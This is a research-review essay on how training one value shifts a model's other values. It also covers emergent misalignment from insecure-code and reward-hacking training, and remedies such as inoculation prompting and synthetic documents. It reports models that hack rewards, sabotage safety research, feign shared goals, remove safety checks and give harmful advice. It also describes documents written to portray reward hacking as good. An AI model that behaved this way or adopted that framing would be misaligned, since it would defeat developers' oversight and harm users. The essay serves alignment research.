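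## Training one value into a model and measuring the others

Kumar and colleagues changed what a model believed about its users and found that its behavior changed too. Developers more often try to change behavior directly, by training a model to be more honest or more empathetic, and this may affect its other values. To judge those effects, researchers first have to decide what counts as a consistent set of values.

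### What consistency could mean

Consistency might mean only that no two values contradict each other. This standard is easy to meet, because values can clash in one situation without being contradictory. A doctor who values honesty and kindness can usually act on both, and only sometimes has to choose. Even a single value can require incompatible actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a guard forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child, so a clash like hers doesn't show that anything is wrong with her values.

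A stable order of priorities is more demanding. A model that puts privacy above honesty and honesty above politeness should also put privacy above politeness. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for a common structure of this kind inside five models. Their method learns a component for each value from the model's internal activity, then uses the difference between two components to predict which value will win a conflict. It worked moderately well even on pairs of values whose outcomes were not used to train it, scoring 0.69 to 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictions were weaker for conflicts between two protective values. The models' priorities therefore share some structure but fall well short of a fixed ranking.

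Consistency could also mean giving the same judgement in cases that are alike in every relevant way. A model that condemns "cheating on an exam" should also condemn "bending the rules during an exam" if the two phrases describe the same act. The right judgement is harder to determine when the cases differ, for example when someone cheats on a loyalty test set by a dictator, because whether the difference matters is itself a moral question.

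### Why there is no answer key

RippleEdits uses rules such as "siblings have the same mother", but there is no agreed list of rules for which values follow from which, and some philosophers doubt that there could be one. Moral particularists hold that whether an act is right depends on the combination of features in each case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one of their main motivations is that philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without reaching wide agreement on any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious version, on which there may be some principles but good moral judgement doesn't depend on them.

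Generalists hold that rational moral judgement depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* gives two candidates for a single ultimate principle: maximise happiness impersonally, and act only on maxims that everyone could follow as a universal law. If a model accepts the first, and a certain lie would make people less happy than the truth would, then the lie is wrong. If the lie would make them happier, the judgement should reverse. Other generalists defend weaker rules, for example that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even if something else outweighs it. These rules support some judgements but don't determine how to weigh one consideration against another.

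Generalism therefore makes an answer key possible but doesn't determine which one to use. Many defenders of the universal-law principle would condemn a lie that made everyone happier. A researcher who scored a model against that principle would mark it down for following the principle of maximizing happiness, and vice versa.

The right consequences also depend on why the model holds the value. A hospital might want its assistant to tell patients the truth because patients have a right to decide about their own care, or because lies tend to come out and lead to lawsuits. The patients' right to decide is also a reason to let them refuse treatment, while the fear of lawsuits may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* describes formal systems that could represent this difference, with one layer for preferences and another for the reasons behind them. But training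 a model to be more honest usually means giving it examples of honest replies without the reasons honesty matters.

### Models are inconsistent before anyone edits them

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers. They tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each before and after post-training. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to disclose a health condition. Each action came with a list of values it supported, and the researchers used the choices to estimate the strength of each value. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. The researchers ranked the values by how early they appeared.

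The two rankings were only weakly correlated, even after post-training made them somewhat more alike. This comparison overstates the inconsistency if the order of arguments is a poor measure of preference, since a writer might start with whichever point is easiest to explain. Comparing long answers with each other avoids this problem because it uses the same measure throughout. Rankings from answers with 5 arguments still agreed poorly with those from answers with 10 or 20, although the 10- and 20-argument rankings agreed better with each other. The models were also less consistent on social questions such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas.

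Other studies differ on how stable models' values are, depending on how they measure them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on choosing an emoji to go with a tweet. Across five identical runs, the answers disagreed for more than half of the queries, while answers to math problems stayed consistent. But several emojis can suit the same tweet, so this is weak evidence about values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that prompt wording moderately affected the values models reported, but that decisions guided by values were highly stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that in earlier work, questionnaire results shifted with the language, question order and answer format, whereas rankings based on many choices between two options were coherent, and more so in larger models.

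Anyone who edits a value therefore needs to test the original model in the same way, with the same answer format and length. Otherwise they might think the edit caused a difference that was already there.

### Inducing fifteen values, one at a time

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of before-and-after comparison. The researchers trained separate copies of eight open-weight models on each of 15 values. Most were qualities developers might want, such as honesty, empathy, creativity, privacy and humour, but the list also included deception and violence. The researchers counted a value as present if another language model detected it in a reply, so they were studying dispositions in how a model writes.

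The training examples came from four public collections of paired replies, in which a person or a model had marked one reply as better. The honesty set contained pairs in which exactly one reply expressed honesty, and that reply was labeled as preferred even if the original judge had rejected it. The number of pairs per value ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour one reply over another. For a prompt p with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, DPO uses the margin

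m = log[π(y⁺|p) / π₀(y⁺|p)] − log[π(y⁻|p) / π₀(y⁻|p)].

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The margin m grows as π rises relative to π₀ for the preferred reply, or falls relative to π₀ for the rejected one. Training minimises the loss −log σ(βm), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a smaller β, the margin has to grow larger before the loss levels off, so the model can move further from the original. Arora and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.1. In the honesty-trained models, lowering it to 0.01 raised the share of replies expressing honesty from 25% to 59%.

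They also tested a prompt that told the model to express the value, both alone and combined with the training. The table shows how often the induced value appeared in 6,360 pieces of writing on political issues, averaged over the 15 values. Base models have had only pre-training, while instruct models have also had post-training.

| Model (% of replies with the induced value) | Original | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
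|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

Training alone barely changed the instruct models, and most of the change came from the prompt. The main results on how values spread come from models that were both trained and prompted. For an instruct model, those results therefore mostly show the effect of asking it to express a value, which is closer to in-context editing than to a lasting change in the weights.

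### Which other values came along

Models induced to be creative often expressed innovation, and those induced to be empathetic expressed understanding. Models induced to be just also expressed fairness, and those induced to be honest also expressed respect and transparency. Arora and colleagues describe these as related values that appear when a model acquires one of them.

Some of these pairs are close to synonyms. The model that labelled the replies could use any words, so it might have described one feature of a reply as both "creativity" and "innovation". The people who checked the training examples had similar trouble and often confused curiosity with engagement. Transparency is a little further from honesty, but the replies used to teach the model honesty were probably quite transparent too. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones, whether or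 not it is the value the researchers chose.

The published ranking also doesn't reliably show which values rose or fell, because it lists the most common values after induction rather than those that changed most. In the post-trained models, "understanding" is among the top five for 11 of the 15 induced values, including violence, but it was probably already common in these models' writing. Prompting a model to express one value clearly reduced the number of different values it expressed.

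Base models induced to be deceptive expressed deception more than any other value, but post-trained models expressed transparency, accountability and understanding instead. Arora and colleagues attribute this to safety training taking precedence. Another possible explanation is that the prompts asked for writing on political issues, so a model told to express deception may have treated it as a topic and written about the harm it does, without any change in the model's values.

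Three things could explain these results: transparency follows from honesty, the two words are associated, or the training replies happened to combine both qualities. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach models to be honest for different reasons, such as the patient's right to decide or the fear of lawsuits, and test whether different values follow. They would also need training replies that are honest without being especially transparent.

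### Safety, human-like language and question answering

Inducing a value also changed how many of 500 harmful requests the models refused. Empathy, honesty, legality and privacy made them refuse more often, while violence and deception made them refuse less. Creativity lowered refusals the most, even though it has no obvious connection with helping people do harm.

The reversed preferences trained a model towards replies that the original judges had rejected, but the number of reversals can't explain the difference. About 49% of the creativity pairs were reversed, compared with 55% of the honesty pairs, and honesty made the models refuse more. The rejected replies might still have been bad in different ways. A refusal may also look uncreative, so that both the training and the prompt favoured attempting the task. That would be a pattern in how people write creative replies, and the value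 of creativity gives no reason for it.

The effect on human-like language was more uniform. With every induced value, models expressed more empathy, did more to validate the user's feelings or views, and expressed fewer desires of their own. Some effects did fit the value. For example, a model induced to be humorous made more claims about having a physical body. But even inducing violence or deception made models more validating, so that increase probably doesn't depend on the particular value. It could come from the prompts or from a feature common to all the training collections. The researchers compared each copy with the original model, so training another copy on randomly chosen pairs would help to show how much of the change comes from the training in general.

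Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and training for honesty improved the instruct models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. An earlier study had found that training models to be warmer, using replies rewritten by GPT-4, made their answers less accurate. Arora and colleagues suspect that their models stayed accurate because the preference collections were designed to improve answers to questions. If so, whether training for empathy reduces accuracy depends on the examples used.

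They also repeated the training on one model with a different preference method, and how often each value appeared under the two methods had an average correlation of 0.95. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to DPO, though both methods used the same pairs of replies.

### Comparing the spread with a map of human values

There is no agreed moral standard for which values should go together, so some researchers use Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as care for those close to us and concern for everyone, tend to support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict. The circle describes how people's values go together rather than how they ought to.

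In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used prompts to raise or lower one of these values in four models, and also tried further training on one of them. They measured whether the shifts in different values went together across scenarios, which I'll call coupling. Similar gains on the target value could come with different amounts of coupling. When the target was security, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.08 with a coupling score of 0.11, and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.07 with a score of 0.15. The values with the strongest coupling often included conformity, tradition and security, which are close together on the circle. But all the scores are low. Their size implies that they leave out each value's perfect correlation with itself. If so, scores of 0.11 and 0.15 correspond to typical correlations of only about 0.04 and 0.05 between two values.

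In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found a closer match with some steering methods, which shift a model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. They placed 20 values around the circle, 18 degrees apart, and took the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity, so neighbours should score 0.95 and opposites −1.

One group of methods finds a direction for each value by comparing the model's activity on answers that express the value with its activity on neutral answers. On a 9-billion-parameter base model, the similarities between these directions correlated with the circle at 0.27 to 0.51. Another group searches for a shift that makes the desired answers more likely. These methods raised the target value about as well, but their correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12. Steering towards one value with the comparison methods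 tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the search methods had less predictable effects.

Here the same value had different consequences depending on the method used to induce it. This is evidence against a simple account of reasons, such as the one in Doyle's system, where a belief has the same consequences however it was acquired.

The results with the comparison methods held up when Abootorabi and colleagues paraphrased every question and answer, so wording alone doesn't explain them. They could still come from meanings that often occur together in human writing. Some training examples also expressed several values at once, which would make neighbouring values look more alike. Using mostly examples with a single value lowered the correlations, but the difference between the two groups of methods remained. The correlations were also lower in the post-trained version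 of the model, the kind people normally use.

### Editing a single moral judgement

Value induction is broad by design, but a targeted edit might change one moral judgement and leave the rest alone, as ROME is meant to do with facts. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this in *CounterMoral* with over 1,200 edits covering four ethical frameworks, based on duties and rules, caring relationships, character, and consequences. GPT-4 wrote the edits. One replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" in "cheating on an exam demonstrates dishonesty", and another makes confessing to a mistake demonstrate "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability".

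Most of the tests, done in 2024, used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. The table gives the average scores over the four frameworks for 1,200 specific actions. SERAC stores edits outside the model and sends relevant questions to a second model, and IKE puts the edit in the prompt with examples.

| Test (score out of 100) | Finetuning one layer | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited judgement | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
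| The same edit with the action reworded | 16 | 86 | 27 | 75 | 81 |
| The same edit with the verb reworded | 18 | 93 | 79 | 73 | 57 |

The results were similar across ethical frameworks and differed much more between methods. ROME scored low on reworded actions, as expected, because a new phrase gives the edited layer a different input. The edit was tied to particular words, and it would have scored higher if it had changed the model's judgment of cheating in general.

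LoRA did best, which Ripa and Davies take as a sign that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through the network than factual knowledge. The tests can't establish this, because a model that answered "creativity" about every action would get full marks on both kinds of rewording. To rule that out, we need to know whether the model's answers changed on related cases where they should have stayed the same.

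The researchers checked ten of these for each edit and found almost no change with any method. But they measured the absolute change in the probability of a word. If the model hardly ever used that word for those actions, the word's probability could double and the change would still be close to zero. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that both the measure and the questions were limited.

CounterMoral also doesn't test what a changed judgement would imply, such as whether a student who cheats still deserves to fail. In many cases it isn't clear that anything should follow, because the original and edited descriptions can both be true. Confessing to a mistake can both demonstrate accountability and be self-incriminating, and funding wildlife conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism. Replacing one such description with the other needn't change the moral view, so success on this benchmark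 is mainly evidence that an edit changed the model's wording.

### When one edit shifts many judgements

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed JNO) found much wider effects than Ripa and Davies did. They edited either the action a model would choose in a scenario or its moral judgement of an action, in both ethical and harmful directions. They tested nine open-weight and 20 proprietary models on 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets.

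Edits to the weights reliably changed the chosen response. A single edit could also shift a model's accuracy on moral questions in other datasets. Judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, followed by everyday moral judgements and then judgements about duties. Researchers could edit the proprietary models only through the prompt, and newer models resisted harmful prompts better than older ones.

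The two studies may be compatible. CounterMoral measured small changes in the probability of particular words, mostly in an old model without post-training, whereas Huang and colleagues measured whether newer chat models gave the right verdict. CounterMoral's test could miss a broad change in verdicts.

A model's verdicts can also change broadly without a broad change in its values. Many moral datasets use the same few labels for every question, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". An edit that teaches a model to call one harmful act acceptable might just make it more likely to answer "acceptable", whatever the question. Qin and colleagues saw factual edits fail in a similar way, with the model repeating the new answer to a different question. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong acts, a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%, which could look like a serious moral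 decline.

Repeated labels are a less natural explanation for edits to a model's choice of action, because the available actions differ between scenarios. Huang and colleagues found no substantial difference between editing actions and editing judgements, so repetition probably isn't the full explanation. The edit may have changed a general tendency to choose harmful or ethical options, much as training on narrow bad behaviour can produce emergent misalignment. Accuracy scores can't show whether such a tendency spread because the scenarios shared a moral reason or because the model represents harmful answers in similar ways. A better test would include pairs of scenarios that sound alike but involve acts that are wrong for different reasons, and pairs that sound different but involve acts that are wrong for the same reason.

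## Trying to break the link between reward hacking and wider misalignment

Editing one of a model's moral judgements can shift many others. Emergent misalignment is a larger effect of this kind, in which training a model on one narrow sort of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated settings. Developers can't always keep bad behaviour out of training, so they would like to stop it from spreading. They can try to do this by changing what the model believes about the behaviour before training starts.

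### From insecure code to reward hacking

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in conversations unrelated to code, the finetuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

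The original study also had a version in which users said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. The model again learned to write insecure code, but the researchers found no wider misalignment. So wider misalignment depended on the apparent reason for writing insecure code as well as on the behaviour itself.

The rate of misalignment varies widely between models and tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) repeated the insecure-code training on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and misaligned behaviour rose by only about 4 percentage points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

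Insecure code is an artificial example, since few developers would train on it deliberately. Reward hacking is more realistic because reinforcement learning can teach it by accident. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat in this way. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

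Other groups found weaker effects. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models hacked reliably but did not consistently become misaligned. When the prompt described the available hacks, the most misaligned runs had average misalignment rates of about 4% to 6% across the tests, and most of that came from two workplace scenarios.

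*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports a similar result. One model learned to hack about 80% of the time and still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. However, it became more likely to remove safety checks and to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have.

### Is there a misaligned character inside the model?

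The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including malicious ones, and that narrow training strengthens one of them. A malicious character would write insecure code, so strengthening it helps the model predict the training examples. The same character would also give harmful advice and tell lies, so the model becomes more likely to do those things too.

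Wang and colleagues (not the group behind Tether) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after harmful training, selected 1,000 that had become more active, and strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

The most important of these features responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and also to prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the finetuned models. The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

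Other results fit this account. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused the same broad misalignment as training on insecure code, while good advice on the same subjects didn't. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, even though the model received only a score and had no malicious text to imitate. Some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

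In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment depends more on the training data than it would if the model had acquired a general evil character. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from its representation of the training questions. The greater the distance, the less harmful the model's answers tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.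 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This resembles what happens when a fact is edited, which also disturbs whatever the model represents similarly to that fact.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a single character. Li and colleagues took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in its internal activity most associated with misaligned answers. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead took the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the medical-advice model, the rate rose to 15.3%. If the same character were responsible in both models, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

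Their comparison with role-playing is less convincing. They instructed models to act evil and found almost no average correlation between distance and harm (−0.08, against −0.75 for trained models). But that average combines −0.66 in one model with +0.69 in another. A prompt may also make a model play a character in every context, whereas training might strengthen the character mainly in contexts like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn such "conditional personas". If so, both camps could be partly right, and it would still be unclear how many characters a model has and what triggers each one.

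### Giving the behaviour an innocent explanation

The educational version of the insecure-code experiment suggests that giving the model an innocent reason for the bad behaviour during training could help prevent wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction that requests or permits the behaviour. Developers remove the instruction before using the model.

The instruction can itself be malicious. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples in three experiments. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but they showed much less misalignment elsewhere once the prompt was removed. A likely reason is that the prompt already makes bad answers more probable, so training doesn't have to change the model's behaviour without the prompt as much. The instruction to pretend in Slocum and colleagues'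 experiments had a similar effect on false facts.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used a milder instruction in reinforcement learning, telling models that reward hacking was acceptable during training. The models learned to hack but didn't become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny call this the most reliable remedy tested in that study, and Anthropic has since used it in training its own models.

Golechha and colleagues failed to reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompts. They trained a model with 7 billion weights six times, each time with a different instruction about hacking. The model learned to hack every time, and misalignment in two of the tests was highest with the inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they used one small model and trained it only once with each prompt. They also used a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Later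 runs suggested that more misalignment appears without this penalty, so it may have left too little misalignment for the experiment to detect a benefit.

More seriously, inoculation can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models looked aligned in ordinary tests but became misaligned when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the misalignment. The educational version had the same weakness. A GPT-4.1 model trained on it became misaligned when test questions included cues from the training.

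Other remedies also left some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20% that contained fish were poisonous and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The same problem affects an encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who reduced misalignment from insecure code almost to zero with only 35 small training steps on secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. It passed the standard tests but was still misaligned when they asked for answers formatted as code.

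After inoculation, prompts seem to bring the behaviour back when the model represents them much like the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers were those with the most similar internal representations, and that this similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than the wording did.

### Replacing the prompt with a belief

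Inoculation prompting also requires developers to control the prompts used in training. If a model already believed that hacking is acceptable, that belief might protect it during later training that developers don't control. Jose and Stastny tested this in September 2026 by training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues had done to implant false facts.

The roughly 56,000 documents describe a world in which researchers have come to see reward hacking as useful, because when a model finds a loophole in a test, its developers learn about it and can fix it. One document is an invented magazine article from 2035 about how the field "learned to love the hack". These documents were mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

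The researchers checked the result with 11 tests of belief. The model spoke favourably of hacking when asked directly, relied on the documents' claims in related tasks, and kept to those claims more often than the original model did when challenged and in debate. It also judged examples of hacking from the later training more favourably, whether they were presented as its own work or another model's. The researchers had implanted the belief, as judged by the measures of belief depth in the earlier section.

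The next step was reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Jose and Stastny made five runs with the original model and four with the model trained on the documents. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, taken from simulated conversations and workplace scenarios.

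The model with the documents ended up more misaligned. Its four hacking runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. An exact permutation test gave p = 0.008 (1 in 126), the smallest value possible here, because nine runs can be split into groups of five and four in only 126 ways. This means the two groups don't overlap, but with so few runs the size of the difference is uncertain.

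Inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the prompt, worked in the same setting where training on millions of words of documents had failed. Among models not trained on the documents, those that learned to hack under an inoculation prompt were about as aligned as those that never learned to hack. Inoculation prompts also helped the model trained on the documents, although one of the two was unreliable there.

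Some of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. In one workplace scenario, training on the documents alone raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic. The table excludes this scenario and averages the other nine measures.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
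|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

On these measures the documents made little difference by themselves, but learning to hack then caused about four times as large an increase. When Jose and Stastny trained the same model on problems with the loopholes closed, it reached only 0.334. So most of the increase came from learning to hack, not from reinforcement learning in general.

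The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner, which might have given the misalignment more time to develop. Jose and Stastny think this is unlikely. Both models ended up hacking on almost every attempt, and once every attempt succeeds, training has almost nothing left to reinforce. Misalignment in the model with the documents stopped rising at that point.

### Is adding a link easier than overriding one?

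Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 more documents to check whether documents could influence later training at all. These claim that models that hack rewards also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Learning to hack doesn't normally make Llama more consequentialist, and training on the documents alone didn't either, but after both, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often.

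Jose and Stastny conclude that training on synthetic documents can add a link between two traits but does not easily override one the model already has. Pre-training presumably taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, and it used hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, while the synthetic documents contained about 200 million. A few hundred million tokens may be enough to change what the model says about hacking, but not what else it learns when it starts to hack.

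This explains why the documents might fail, but not why they made things worse. If they had just been too weak, learning to hack should have increased misalignment by about the same amount with or without them. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link. This is plausible because an article arguing that hacking isn't a sign of misalignment has to mention the two together many times. Models can also learn a claim from documents that deny it, as Slocum and colleagues found when they added warnings to their documents.

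The content of the documents may also matter. The magazine article praises systems that find loopholes and report them openly, in contrast to those that exploit them silently, but the reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit them without reporting anything. A model that had absorbed the article's standard could have counted its own hacking as a violation. However, the model rated its hacking outputs more favourably after reading the documents. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

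The consequentialism experiment also differs from the main one in the content of its documents, as well as in whether the link was new. Its documents describe other traits of models that hack, whereas the main experiment's documents mostly argue that hacking is good. A closer comparison would use documents saying that models that hack are otherwise honest and kind.

Jose and Stastny caution that their conclusion may not generalize, because they used one model and one set of training problems, and trained with LoRA. Companies that train models on documents about the models' intended character may use far more text, and could get better results. The distinction between adding a link and overriding one is also a simplification, because the documents did add a link between hacking and helpfulness. The results could also depend on how strong the old link is, how vague the concept is and how precisely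 the documents address it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct further evidence in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They avoided the old link by inventing a word, so the model had no associations with it to override. Their documents explain that AI systems may behave badly for research purposes when this word is present, but behave well otherwise. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on these documents and then on risky advice, with the new word in the prompt. When they tested it without the word, its average rate of broad misalignment was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents.

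This supports the idea that adding is easier, even though the goal here was to limit misalignment rather than spread another trait. But the method didn't work reliably in versions of the model with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Some of the misalignment also came back without the new word when prompts resembled those used in training. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on broad misalignment and better on the risky advice itself.

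### How far other document training carries

Several studies train a model on documents in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, to influence what it learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest success. As Jose and Stastny describe it, the documents link normally unrelated traits, such as liking certain cheeses and holding pro-American values. Training the model to show one trait then makes it more likely to show the other. Like the consequentialism experiment, this adds a new link, and the study didn't try to break an existing one.

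*(Mis)generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) is closer to the failed case. The researchers trained models to help with any request, which can cause emergent misalignment, and tried to limit it. According to Jose and Stastny, training on example conversations that followed a set of written principles worked as well without synthetic documents as with them, and adding the documents left more misalignment that appeared only with certain prompts.

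OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, tested whether such effects survive the long post-training that reasoning models receive. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, and another copy on the same number about systems that choose the wrong one. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

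The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI shift a model's behaviour in the same direction. That paper also warns that tendencies learned early may be hard to overwrite later. The OpenAI results suggest that 340 million tokens of documents weren't enough to create a lasting tendency of this kind:

- On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study.
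- In conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither.
- On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly.

On one of the conversation tests, the model trained on bad examples was better aligned than the one trained on good examples. Korbak and colleagues suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour in later training. If so, the documents' topic mattered more than whether their examples were good or bad.

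Making reward hacking prominent could also do harm. When Golechha and colleagues trained four models on documents that described reward hacks without emphasising any link to misalignment, two became more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. This result and the failure in *Shallow Beliefs* suggest that a developer can't predict a document's effect just from whether it approves of a behaviour.

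### Why the link isn't a justification

In Doyle's notation, we could write the hoped-for effect of inoculation as a single justification:

({the model hacks}, {hacking is allowed}, the model is malicious).

This has the same form as the default about Anna's remote work. Once "hacking is allowed" is in, the conclusion goes out unless something else supports it. This happens whether a user added the "hacking is allowed" node a moment ago or the system has held it for years.

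This fits the success of inoculation prompting and explains why researchers expected the documents to work, but it doesn't fit the result. The model trained on the documents said that hacking was allowed, defended the claim and applied it to its own conduct, yet learning to hack still made it misaligned. It may have had other reasons for the conclusion, but its weights hold only associations of varying strength, not a list of reasons that could be removed one at a time.

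The comparison also fails for inoculation prompting itself. In Doyle's system, the conclusion would return once someone withdrew the permission. But developers withdraw the permission as soon as training ends, and the model mostly stays aligned. The prompt affects which changes training makes to the weights, and removing it later leaves the weights as they are.

Restoring the permission also has the wrong effect, since it would keep the conclusion out in Doyle's system, but a similar prompt can bring the misalignment back in an inoculated model. De Kleer's system is a closer match if we treat the inoculation prompt as an assumption and the bad behaviour as holding only in environments that include it. The match is imperfect because an environment either includes an assumption or doesn't, whereas a model also responds to prompts that resemble the original, including some that mean the opposite.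 Nobody can therefore list in advance all the conditions under which the behaviour will return.
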